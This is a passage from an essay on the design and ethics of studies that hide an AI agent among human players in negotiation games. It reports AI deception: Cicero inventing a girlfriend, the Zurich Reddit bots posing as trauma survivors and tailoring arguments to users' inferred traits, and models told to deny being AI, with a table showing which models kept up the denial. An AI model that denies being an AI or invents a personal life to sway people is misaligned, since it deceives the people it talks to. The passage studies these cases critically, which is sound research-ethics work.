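$$(y_{AA}-y_{AH})-(y_{HA}-y_{HH})=-22-(-10)=-12$$

With an interaction this large, averages hide how much the effect of the AI's conduct depends on the label. Its conduct raises cooperation by ten points when people think it is human and lowers it by two when they think it is an AI. A study that used only truthful labels would compare 48 with 60 percent and conclude that the AI won less cooperation. A fully hidden study would compare 70 with 60 percent and conclude that it won more. Both comparisons are correct, but neither shows how much of the difference comes from the label.

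Researchers who only want to measure the effect of hiding the AI can run just the bottom row, which gives the 22-point drop. They need the top row to find out whether a person with the same label would see a drop too. With equal numbers in all four cells, the interaction has twice the standard error of the average label effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many players.

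In negotiation, "the same conduct" means the same program with the same instructions, but the program's behaviour can still vary. For example, people who think they are writing to an AI may be curt, and the AI may reply curtly. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* limited this by giving its bot one of three fixed strategies: contribute everything, contribute nothing, or match the group's previous average. A negotiating agent can't be that rigid, but researchers can analyse each participant's first message or offer, sent before the participant has seen how the agent behaves.

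Another option is to write the messages beforehand. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025), 94 people each wrote one message in a trust game, half of them with AI suggestions, and 602 others decided how far to trust the sender. The researchers also varied what recipients learned about the AI's help. Showing identical messages under different labels keeps the sender's conduct the same, but it removes the back-and-forth of a negotiation.

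The two-by-two design requires false labels in two of its cells. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) used none. Its 1,152 students played with other people or with one of three kinds of AI agent, and either saw a truthful label or read that they were interacting with "intelligent machines or humans". This approach gives a less precise answer. If people in the invented example treated an unlabelled AI as halfway between the two labels, they would cooperate 59 percent of the time, and revealing the AI would seem to lower cooperation by 11 percentage points instead of 22.

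*Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* (2020) recorded both the real identity of players in a video game and what others believed them to be. People trusted a sociable AI less than a human player, 2.4 against 4.1 out of 7, and whether they believed the player was human made no detectable difference to that trust. But their beliefs came partly from how the player behaved, so asking players what they think their partner is cannot replace assigning labels at random.

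### How many games

Six people who meet the same AI in one game do not give six independent opinions of it. They react to the same betrayals and talk to each other. Suppose researchers run $G$ games with $m$ people in each, and everyone rates the AI once. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the ratings and $r$ the correlation between two ratings from the same game. The sum of one game's ratings has variance $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2$, where the second term comes from the pairs of people who influence each other or share the same events. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the game's average rating:

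$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the total number of ratings by it gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. With 40 games, six people in each and $r=0.1$, the design effect is $1+5\times0.1=1.5$, so 240 ratings are equivalent to 160 independent ones. With $r=0.3$, they are equivalent to 96.

Asking each person more questions doesn't solve this. If everyone rated the AI ten times and $r$ stayed at 0.1, the 2,400 ratings would count as about 348 independent ratings, and adding more ratings from the same 40 games could never raise that number above 400. Money is usually better spent on more games than on more questions.

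For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a player trusted the AI at the end, detecting a change from 45 to 55 percent with 80 percent power takes about 390 independent answers per condition. With the design effect of 1.5, that becomes nearly 600 people, or just under 100 games, per condition. An experiment with 40 hidden and 40 disclosed games would be too small to detect a change of that size reliably.

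Researchers could run fewer games by telling only some players in each game about the AI, because comparing players within a game controls for its luck and betrayals. This is risky in a negotiation game, since a player who knows about the AI can easily tell the others.

When planning their sample, Godazgar and colleagues calculated that 2,000 people would make about 666 independent groups of three, enough for 90 percent power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* counted people instead and reported about 40 independent observations in each of its six conditions, but those people played in groups of three, so each condition had only about 13 groups. A rough correction for this suggests that its main finding, that the AI label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, would still hold if the correlation within groups was below about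 0.4, but not if it was much higher.

### Players who come back

In Cicero's league, 82 people filled the 240 human seats, almost three seats each, so even 160 is too high a count for a study like that. O'Neill and colleagues' 40 participants played between one and six games each, for a total of 82. A suspicious or unusually trusting person who plays six games affects the result six times and makes those games more alike.

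Returning players may also recognise the AI, as some players did with Cicero, or may have heard about it from an earlier opponent. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) found that playing with a bot affected how people later treated other people, so an all-human game is not a clean comparison for anyone who has just played with the AI.

Ideally, each person should play only one game. If too few people are available, researchers should treat each person's first game as the main result and analyse later games separately, with a statistical model that allows for differences between people as well as between games. Anyone who has learned from a debriefing that an AI was playing can't then take part in a condition where the AI's presence is hidden.

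### What to decide before the first game

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. In these experiments, the most important part is the rule for players who suspect an AI. Dropping them can reverse the result, even though it seems reasonable because the concealment failed.

In another invented example, 30 of 100 players in games with an AI suspect that someone is a program, and 10 of 100 do in all-human games. Suspicious players support the AI, or the person who takes its seat in all-human games, 20 percent of the time. The other players support the AI 60 percent of the time and the person 55 percent. Across all players, the AI gets support 48 percent of the time and the person 51.5 percent. If the researchers exclude suspicious players, the AI comes out ahead, 60 percent to 55, because they have removed more players who rarely give support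 from the AI games than from the all-human games.

The main analysis should therefore include all players, and a second analysis should leave out the suspicious ones. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* ran its analysis with and without the 44 of its 236 participants who doubted what they had read about their group, and found no significant label effect in either analysis.

People who leave can distort results in the same way, especially if they quit because the AI betrayed them. Zhu and colleagues recruited 324 people and lost a quarter of them, partly because they excluded any group in which someone did not finish. The excluded people had similar trust in AI and experience beforehand to those who remained, which is reassuring, but their games may still have differed. Researchers should decide in advance whether a game continues after someone leaves. If a second AI fills the empty seat, they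 should count that game as a different condition.

The plan should also name one main outcome and one main comparison. *When Trust Collides* tested the effects of the partner's stated identity, the participant's gender and the interaction between these two factors on four measures, twelve tests in all. If none of these effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 46 percent.

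Finally, researchers should choose the number of games based on the smallest effect they would care about. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* had planned to base its sample size on the effect in a pilot study, but that effect was so close to zero that the calculation would have required an unrealistically large sample. The researchers did not preregister the 5-token limit they used to judge whether a difference was meaningful. Setting it beforehand would have made their finding of no meaningful difference more convincing.

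## Deciding whether the AI may be hidden: consent, debriefing and law

An ethics board reviewing one of these studies must decide whether researchers may include an AI among players who have not agreed to play with one. In the United States, the board is called an institutional review board (IRB), and its main rulebook is the Common Rule. The current version dates from January 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies published a joint revision (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

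The Common Rule covers research that those departments conduct or support, so it may not apply to a study that a company pays for itself. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* notes that state law and the host institution's policies still apply to such studies. The conditions below are therefore a useful test even for a study like Meta's, which may not have been required to meet them.

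### The exemption for online games

A negotiation game with a hidden AI may be exempt from most of the Common Rule's requirements. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults and gives playing an online game as an example. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The data must also be anonymous, harmless if disclosed, or protected by safeguards that a review board has checked.

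If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of a study, the exemption applies only if those people agreed beforehand to take part, knowing that they would be unaware of or misled about its nature or purposes. Researchers call this authorised deception.

Universities disagree about whether the clause applies when researchers only withhold information. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* requires an advance agreement for deception but not for incomplete disclosure, while Brown University asks for one in both cases. An unannounced AI player also fits badly under incomplete disclosure. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* illustrates that category with a quiz whose takers don't know that the study is about background noise. An AI player is much closer to one of the guide's examples of deception, the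 confederate, who poses as a participant but acts on the researcher's instructions.

Cicero's league would fail even on Maine's more lenient reading, because participants must agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection, whether or not the study uses deception. Someone who joins an ordinary game on a public website has agreed to neither.

### Five conditions for doing without consent

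Researchers who can't use the exemption can ask the board for a waiver, which removes the need for consent, or an alteration, which keeps a consent form but lets them omit or change parts of it, such as the description of the procedures. Both require the board to find that the same five conditions hold.

An alteration of consent can't change the general requirements for consent, and one of these is that people receive the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. If a reasonable player would want to know that an opponent may be a program, a board can't approve a form that omits this, even when all five conditions hold. A waiver removes that requirement along with the form. Read literally, the rules could therefore give a board more freedom to approve telling players nothing than telling them most of the truth. It would be perverse to choose silence for that reason, but a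 board should know whether it is granting an alteration or a waiver.

Suppose researchers now propose to repeat Meta's league. One AI would play with six people on a public website that carries a general notice, and the players would receive an explanation at the end.

The study must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life. Losing a two-hour board game to a player who lies easily meets this standard, since Diplomacy players do this for fun. The messages the language model might write are a greater concern. Bakhtin and colleagues found that their filters stopped most but not all toxic messages. Players may also confide in someone who seems to be a friendly ally. Meta therefore had webDiplomacy remove personal details from messages before Cicero received them, using software that had missed nothing when checked against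 100 games redacted by hand. A review board should ask for a similar safeguard today, especially if the agent sends players' messages to a commercial AI company. It should also ask how the researchers will keep children out and who can stop a game in progress.

Next, the researchers must show that they couldn't practicably do the research without the waiver. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia warns its researchers that they often misread this requirement, and that showing it would be impracticable to get consent isn't enough. The protocol is weakest on this requirement. Meta's two aims, to test whether Cicero could pass as a person and to keep players from joining forces against it, are reasons to hide *which* seat the AI has. Neither clearly requires hiding that some games contain an AI, and Wongkamjan and colleagues had no trouble running 24 games with players who knew. Researchers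 need to stay completely silent about AI only if they want to study how people behave when they have no reason to think of it. In that case, they could first run a small pilot with consenting players to measure how much a warning changes play.

Another condition is that researchers may use identifiable private information only if the study wouldn't be practicable without it. They need to connect each account with its games and to reach people afterwards, but they don't need names in the data they analyse. Most boards would accept a separate key that links accounts to pseudonyms and that the researchers delete after the debriefing.

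The waiver must also not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. It is doubtful that the protocol meets this condition either, partly because league players care about their standing and a hidden AI can win a tournament, as Cicero did. Researchers can fix that problem by leaving the AI's games out of ratings and prizes. It is harder to make up for the lost chance to refuse. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, and nobody knows how many Diplomacy players would object to a hidden AI. Researchers could find out by describing the study to people from the same community who will not be in it and asking whether they would object. Even a modest share of objectors would affect most games. If a fifth of players would have refused, only about 26 percent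 of six-person groups would include no objectors ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$).

Finally, participants should receive more information afterwards whenever appropriate. Meta did this, and a new study could do it sooner and more fully.

So a board could reasonably approve the league on risk, data and debriefing, but still reject it because saying nothing to players was unnecessary and took away their chance to refuse. Authorised deception would largely address both objections, and Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* recommends it whenever possible.

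### Psychologists and economists

Psychologists also have a professional code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). A replacement is due, but *Ethics Committee Presents*, from the association's August 2026 convention programme, still describes it as a draft. Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* gives the wording of the current standard on deception, 8.07. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let people withdraw their data.

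Meta debriefed players after the experiments had ended, which would be at or near the code's final deadline. Someone who played in August 2022 could have waited until October or later to be told. Meta also asked for permission to publish conversations, but this was narrower than a right to withdraw data from the analysis.

Experimental economists are stricter about deception. Their journals usually reject studies that deceive participants, and *Experimental Economics* won't consider them. The main reason is practical. Economists pay participants according to their choices, so participants have to believe what the instructions say about the payments and the other players. A laboratory that misleads people may make participants suspicious in later studies, both its own and those of other laboratories.

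The evidence for this harm is mixed. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter misled some participants about who their partners were, then invited everyone to another experiment. The deception affected who came back and, to some extent, how they played. Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson ran a similar test and found that deceived participants came to expect more deception but did not behave differently. Students who take part in experiments tend to mind deception much less than the economists do, and many already assume that laboratories practise it.

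Economists disagree about where deception begins. John Hey argued that telling participants something false is deception but not telling them something isn't, and many of his colleagues accept that distinction. It allows researchers to include an unannounced AI as long as they never state that everyone is human. Yet many experimental economists consider letting participants mistake a computer player for a person one of the more deceptive practices in use, worse, for example, than announcing that an experiment has ten rounds and then adding ten more. Their view is reasonable, because a player who reads "you will negotiate with six other participants" will picture six people, and the researchers know this when they choose those words. Researchers who rely on Hey's distinction should at least check every line of the instructions, the lobby and the player profiles for phrases that imply a human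 opponent.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly operated AI accounts on the forum, where Reddit users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Unlike players in a negotiation game, these users had not accepted bluffing as part of the rules.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the AI could tailor its argument to them. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers' draft reported that the AI earned deltas at three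 to six times the human rate.

The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. They apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that the test needed people who were unaware of it. They also said that a researcher had checked each comment before it was posted. The moderators were not persuaded and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members.

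An ethics committee had reviewed the plan. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The moderators also said that the researchers had later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

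The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply wrong morally and legally, and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university announced stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before a study starts.

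A hidden AI in Diplomacy is a milder case. Players argue about fleets rather than their own beliefs and traumas, and they expect other players to lie about the game. webDiplomacy also cooperated with Meta and had told its users about AI research. But a game agent can still commit the same fault on a small scale by inventing a private life, as Cicero did when it claimed to have a girlfriend. An ethics board can require researchers to block such claims, because they can study bargaining without them.

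The case also shows why researchers need both the platform's permission and its users' consent. If the operator forbids bots, researchers shouldn't start, however good their consent forms are. The operator's permission doesn't count as consent from the players. In a seven-player game, the AI writes to the six human players and records what they do, so all six are research subjects, as is anyone who later takes over an abandoned seat. If only five have enrolled, the researchers don't have the consent they need for that game. The cleanest arrangement is a separate queue on the site for enrolled players only, with substitutes drawn from the same list.

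### Disclosure laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Telling players in a debriefing is therefore too late. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, so a university that builds an agent for its own study could be a provider. The Act can also apply to providers outside the Union if their systems produce output for use there, so researchers elsewhere need to consider it if they have players in the Union.

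Article 2 determines whether research is exempt from the duty. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) write in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. This summary is right, but the article contains two exclusions with different limits, and those details matter for a live game on a public site.

Paragraph 6 excludes AI systems specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The exclusion has no exception for research in public places. An agent built for one experiment and switched off afterwards fits this wording well, even if it plays on an open website.

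Paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development activity before a system goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". A study on a public game site takes place outside the laboratory, but it may not count as real-world testing. The Act defines such testing partly by its purpose, which includes checking whether the system conforms to the Act, and a study of how people bargain has a different purpose. A company that tries out a future product on unsuspecting players has a weaker case for exclusion under paragraph 8, and it can't rely on paragraph 6 either, since research is not its sole purpose.

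Most new studies will fall in between, because researchers now usually build an agent from a commercial language model and instructions. One of the Act's recitals says that AI systems not developed solely for research remain subject to the Act when researchers use them. The researchers could argue that the agent is a new system made only for their experiment, whatever model it contains. The wording allows both readings, so a university planning such a study with European players should get legal advice or tell the players that an AI is in the game.

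Disclosure laws in the American states are mostly narrower. California's bot law of 2019 forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Votes within a game, such as those to eliminate a suspected werewolf, don't count as elections, so an ordinary research game is outside the law. Maine's law applies to trade and commerce, and Utah's general duty applies in consumer transactions when the customer asks whether they are dealing with an AI. These laws could matter if a games company used the hidden AI to sell upgrades or keep subscribers playing. California's newer law on companion chatbots exempts bots in video games only if they stick to the game and can't hold a conversation on unrelated subjects. A negotiating agent based on a general-purpose model can easily hold such conversations unless its designers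 prevent it, though it may not count as a companion chatbot at all.

A legal experiment can still be a bad idea. Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI. They rate each project on severity, reversibility, scale, the vulnerability of those affected and the ethical principles at stake, and the worst score sets the project's level. A hidden agent in a closed league of consenting players would probably fall under the second level, which covers extended deception in "bounded or consented environments" and calls for researchers to restrict access to the code and follow guidelines on what to publish. For games in particular, they name real money, personal information and lasting effects on players' judgement as dangers. A board could usefully ask about these dangers whatever it thinks of the levels.

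### What players could know instead

Researchers who give up complete silence have several options:

| What players learn beforehand | What they accept by playing | Main cost to the results |
|---|---|---|
| A general notice on the website | A site where AI sometimes plays | Nobody knows who read or remembers it |
| The researchers will mislead them about something | An unspecified deception | Players look for a trick |
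| Some games in the study include an AI | A possible AI opponent | Some suspicion in every game |
| This game includes an AI, seat not given | A certain AI opponent | Players hunt for the AI |

The general notice disturbs play least but is the weakest form of consent. Researchers can strengthen it by showing it when people join a game and asking them to confirm it, which makes it much like the third option.

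Authorised deception has critics among researchers. *Deceiving subjects*, a trade article for people who work with ethics boards, describes a dispute at the University of Utah, where some board members wanted consent forms to warn participants that they weren't being told everything. Researchers there, including the psychologist Rhodewalt, replied that the warning could bias participants. It may also attract only people who don't mind being deceived, which is a serious problem in a study of trust. Still, the warning doesn't mention AI, so participants who expect a trick may suspect the scoring or the purpose of the study instead of the player in Turkey.

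Telling people that a particular game includes an AI creates more problems for the study. With one AI among six opponents, each opponent has a 17 percent chance of being the AI, and players have good reason to try to work out which one it is. Researchers also can't truthfully give this notice in the all-human games they need for comparison, so the two groups would differ in what they were told as well as in who was playing.

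For most studies, the best choice is to tell all players that some games include an AI, which is true whether or not their own game has one. If half the games include an AI, the chance that any given opponent is one falls to about 8 percent, and players can't be sure that their game has an AI at all. The notice may lower trust, but it does so in the comparison games too. Researchers who use it can't measure how much players would trust each other if they had never thought about AI. They could estimate part of the notice's effect by giving it to half the groups and a general warning of deception to the other half, provided that players in both halves have agreed in advance.

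Telling players which seat the AI holds changes the game most. Christoph March reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people act more selfishly and more rationally towards them, and can often exploit them. In a study by Godazgar and colleagues, people in mixed groups who were falsely labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less per round than those labelled human. Ethics boards can approve outright false statements under the right conditions. A Dublin board accepted the false labels in this study, in which participants gave informed consent to the experiment and the researchers did not lie to them about payment or the consequences of their choices. Only 9.2 percent of those asked said they had doubted that the players labelled AI were AI.

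### Debriefing and withdrawal

In a debriefing, researchers have to ask players about any suspicions before revealing anything, as Godazgar and colleagues did, because afterwards many people will feel that they knew all along. Researchers can then say which player was the AI, which messages it wrote, why they hid it and what they recorded. Players in all-human games also need a debriefing, because they may meet each other again and someone may still believe that the ally who betrayed them was a machine.

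According to Radford University's *Deception in Research*, one aim of a debriefing is to repair trust, both in the researchers who ran the study and in researchers generally. A form email is unlikely to achieve that. Meta's offer of direct contact with the researchers was better, and a board could add an independent address for complaints.

Debriefing is hard to time in a small community. If researchers explain everything after each game, the rest of the league will hear by the evening. If they wait until the end of the study, early players spend weeks with a false belief and may have forgotten the game by the time they can object. The psychologists' code allows the delay but prefers an immediate explanation. Researchers can shorten the wait by running all the games within a few days, or avoid the problem by recruiting strangers who don't talk to one another. Skipping the debriefing because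 it might upset players is much harder to defend than delaying it, since players had reason to know about a deception that would upset them.

Virginia Tech's *Research with Deception* advises letting people withdraw their consent at the debriefing. This is difficult in a negotiation game because one person's data is hard to separate from everyone else's. In Diplomacy, for example, deleting England's messages removes the context for Germany's replies, and deleting England's orders makes the rest of the board unintelligible. If one player in ten withdraws, about 47 percent of six-person games lose at least one player ($1-0.9^6\approx0.47$), so dropping every affected game would ruin most studies. It would also bias the remaining sample, because people whom the AI has just betrayed are probably the most likely to withdraw.

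Before recruitment, researchers should decide which data they will delete if a player withdraws, and state this in the consent form. A workable rule is to delete all of the player's messages and survey answers, remove quotations of the player from other players' messages, and keep only the anonymous orders and the final score. Players who were never given a consent form haven't agreed to this rule, so if one of them asks for everything to be deleted, the researchers have no good grounds for keeping even the orders and should be prepared to lose the data from that game.

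## Running the AI's seat

A program can write to six players at once and produce a paragraph in seconds. Unless researchers limit this, they are partly measuring speed. A player who always answers first may win support only because everyone else is still typing. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people may have reacted to how much Cicero wrote as well as to what it wrote.

The cleanest control is a limit that applies to everyone, like the eight-message cap on conversations in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game. Diplomacy and Mafia have no such limit, so researchers have to set the agent's pace themselves. They should report how they set it, along with the number and length of each player's messages and how quickly each player replied.

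### How Cicero timed its messages

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate model, the message scheduler, on the timing of messages between people in past games. For each of the six other players, the scheduler predicted whether Cicero should write and, if so, how long it should wait first. Copying the average player would have made Cicero too quiet, because the top 5 percent of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The team therefore added two rules. Cicero tried to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years, and on any turn to players it planned to cooperate with.

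The team couldn't use the predicted waiting times. The records of past games didn't show when turns had started or ended, and the scheduler often planned messages for just before the deadline or after it. The team kept only the scheduler's decision on whether to write. Cicero then sent the message after 15 seconds, or once it had finished planning and writing it if that took longer. Its pauses depended on this rule and the speed of its hardware, and did not imitate human timing.

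Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write one message on a machine with eight graphics processors, which is slow when a turn lasts five minutes. The team gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update Cicero's orders. This let Cicero answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

Normally, any incoming message made Cicero restart its draft. In fast games, messages arrived faster than it could finish a draft, so it might never have sent anything. The team therefore made each machine restart only when the player it was writing to sent a message. As a result, Cicero could write to England without taking account of what France had told it a few seconds earlier. A researcher who later finds the two conversations inconsistent could mistake this lag for deceit.

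Short turns helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, and they also hid how quickly it replied. A person with five minutes for six conversations has 50 seconds for each, so a reply after 20 seconds is unremarkable. With 24-hour turns, a partner who answered within half a minute at any time of day would soon look strange. People probably also make more mistakes when they hurry, which would make an AI's mistakes less noticeable.

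### What Cicero's filters did

The classifiers that rejected 53 percent of Cicero's drafts in the league were imprecise. The team chose their settings using 1,448 messages from earlier games, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. These settings caught 90 percent of the nonsense but flagged 63 percent of all the messages, including more than half of the sensible ones. About 34 of the 533 messages that passed, or 6 percent, would still have been nonsense. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at that rate about eight per game would have been nonsense. This estimate is rough because the league had different messages and additional filters, but it suggests that players had mistakes to notice.

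Some filters also changed Cicero's style. One blocked exact repeats within a turn, and another blocked a very short message if the previous message to the same player had also been very short. As a result, Cicero couldn't answer "ok" twice in a row, as a person can.

Researchers should explain what each filter was for. A filter for insults or gibberish has little to do with bargaining, but one that drops the drafts with the lowest expected score, as Cicero's did at important moments, is part of the negotiating strategy. If a study describes only the messages sent, readers can't tell whether the language model rarely wrote drafts that gave away a planned attack or a filter removed them.

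### *Time to Talk*

Eckhaus and colleagues designed their Mafia agent around the decision of when to speak. The agent works in four steps:

1. A program repeatedly shows a language model the group chat, with the time of each message, and asks whether to send something now or wait.
2. The wording of this request depends on how much the agent has already said. With $n$ players still in the game, an equal share of the messages is $1/n$. If the agent is below that share, the request encourages it to talk, and if it is above, the request tells it to hold back.
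3. If the answer is to send, a second request asks the model to write the message.
4. The program waits one second for each word before posting, to allow for typing. Messages that arrive in the meantime don't change the text.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, for both steps because their computing budget was limited. They put one agent into each of 21 games with 7 to 12 players. The 64 human participants played an average of 2.25 games each, with a new character name each time to make them harder to recognise. All of them had signed a consent form and knew that one player was an AI, but not which one. A university ethics committee had approved the study.

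The agent talked about as often as people did, but its messages were quite different:

| Average per player | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a daytime phase | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Words in a message | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Different words used in a game | 32 | 67 |

The gaps between messages were also similar, though the agent's varied slightly less. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent decides when to speak as a person would. The match in quantity is less impressive, because the requests constantly pushed the agent towards an equal share. It is still a useful control, since the player who talked most during the day in these games was much more likely to be voted out. An agent with no limit might have lost for talking too much, whatever it said.

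Across the whole dataset, however, the agent sent 211 of the 2,558 messages, about 8 percent, when an equal share would have been nearly 13 percent. The total may include game announcements or other messages that the daytime averages leave out. A study that reports how often its agent sends messages should state which messages it counted.

The request to be as talkative as everyone else probably also pushed the agent to post before it had anything to say in one published chat, where it was a mafia player called Jackie. Eighteen seconds after the game opened, it posted that it was still thinking about another player's joke, and eleven seconds later that it was still working out its thoughts. Another player teased it for this, since the game had only just started.

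Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as people, both as mafia and as a bystander. With only 21 games, an observed win rate near 50 percent could be wrong by about 20 percentage points in either direction, and the estimates for each role are even less certain. The timing didn't hide the agent very well, since people identified it in just under 60 percent of cases, far more often than they would have by guessing at random.

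The content of its messages probably gave the AI away. After learning which player was the AI, people rated its timing at 3.2 out of 5, the relevance of its messages at 3.0 and its similarity to a human at 2.6. Knowing this may have made them harsher. A statistical classifier separated the agent's messages from human ones almost perfectly, with an F-score of 0.98, though the paper doesn't mention testing it on messages it wasn't trained on. One encouraging result for a negotiation study is that researchers can use a simple rule to bring an agent's pace close to that of the other players, and then look for differences in what it writes.

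### If a player asks whether it is an AI

A player may ask the agent whether it is an AI, either seriously or as a joke. The agent can deny it, deflect the question, or admit it and end the game. The researchers have to choose the response before the first game, or the language model will improvise and its answer may vary from game to game.

A denial keeps the game going, but the researchers are then no longer just staying silent but lying to someone who wanted to know. It may be illegal where disclosure laws apply. It can also make people trust the agent more than they would have if nobody had asked. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a week-long study of romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) instructed a chatbot to deny being an AI. One participant asked their chat partner about using AI, believed his excuse that he was typing between work projects, and became convinced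 that he was real. In a negotiation game, researchers would also need to count the denials they ordered separately from the agent's in-game deception.

The agent can avoid a plainly false statement by deflecting, perhaps with a joke or by going back to discussing fleets. But deflecting can mislead a player just as effectively, and leaving a serious question unanswered may raise suspicion. A language model will also deflect more smoothly in some conversations than in others, which adds variation unrelated to negotiation.

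If a player asks whether an AI is in the game, admitting it is the most honest answer and lets the player decide whether to go on. But if one person in twenty asks, about a quarter of games with six people will end early, and losing the most suspicious players will make the agent look more trusted than it was. Players who are losing could also ask just to cancel the game. Admitting it privately and continuing the game avoids these problems, but the player who asked can tell the rest of the table.

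A fourth option is available if everyone has agreed beforehand to a study in which some games include an AI. The rules can forbid all players, human or AI, from discussing during the game whether they are human. If asked, the agent can then truthfully say that the rules don't allow the question, and people can say the same. Anyone who seriously wants to know can ask a member of the research team, get a true answer and leave. The rule reminds players that an AI might be present, but they already know that from the consent form. A study that doesn't mention AI to players can't use this rule, which is another reason to mention it.

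### Will a model keep denying it?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether different models would keep denying that they were AI. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions from their romance-scam study and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each question 20 times in separate sessions. None of the 300 sessions produced an admission.

Those models are now old, and newer ones behave less uniformly. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports a later test by the same researchers, which isn't in their paper. They again instructed models to pose as humans and hide that they were AI:

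| Model | Asked whether it was an AI or a bot | Told that the deception was unethical and to admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Never admitted it | Never admitted it |
| GPT-5.5 | Admitted it in fewer than half of conversations | Admitted it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Never admitted it | Admitted it |

Greenberg doesn't say how many conversations there were, or how reliably GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave in when pressed. Even so, the pattern would be a serious problem for an experiment that relied on denial, because whether a player learned the truth would depend on the model and on how the player phrased the question. Persistent players would know they were playing with an AI while others at the same table did not. Researchers need to test many phrasings of the question on the exact model and instructions they plan to use. If the agent still admits being an AI during a game, they should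 record when and who saw it, because the disclosure condition changes from that point.

The company that supplies the model may also object. An Anthropic spokesperson told Greenberg that the company's policy prohibits using its platform to impersonate a human. CNA's *They did actually feel real* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts of a studio whose dating apps used AI personas instructed never to say they were automated. That commercial deception involved at least 25,000 people and was very different from a small study with ethics approval. But researchers who tell an agent to deny being an AI could still lose access to the model halfway through their study, so they should get the company's written permission first.

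### A persona is part of the experiment

Giving the agent a name, a job and a life story to make it seem more natural is an experimental treatment, just like changing the model or the label, because people may trust the agent for its persona rather than for how it negotiates. If an agent with a warm and detailed life story gets more support than people who play as themselves, researchers can't tell whether the language model or the story caused the difference.

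Gressel and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by giving their human partners the same instructions as the chatbot and similar personas. The comparison still wasn't equal, because software made the chatbot's messages look like casual texting and delayed its replies. Participants were comparing a person with a disguised AI, which was right for a study of scams but would be a poor choice for a study of bargaining.

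Even an agent without a life story has a style that its designers chose. Bakhtin and colleagues set Cicero to write like the top fifth of players by rating. They also guided its opening messages with examples written by Diplomacy experts, and reviewers who compared 121 pairs of messages preferred the guided version in 73 percent of them. Eckhaus and colleagues told their agent that it had an outgoing personality but didn't want everyone's eyes on it all the time. Readers need to know about these choices to interpret the agent's results.

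Most negotiation studies would do best to start with an agent known only by its seat, such as Turkey, that makes no claims about a life outside the game. To learn what a persona adds, researchers can randomly assign games to an agent with or without one, or give people the same character to play. They should publish the full instructions where possible. Gressel and colleagues withheld theirs because scammers could use them, but offered verified researchers access to the source code subject to ethical review, which is a sensible compromise when the instructions are dangerous.

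### Safeguards during play

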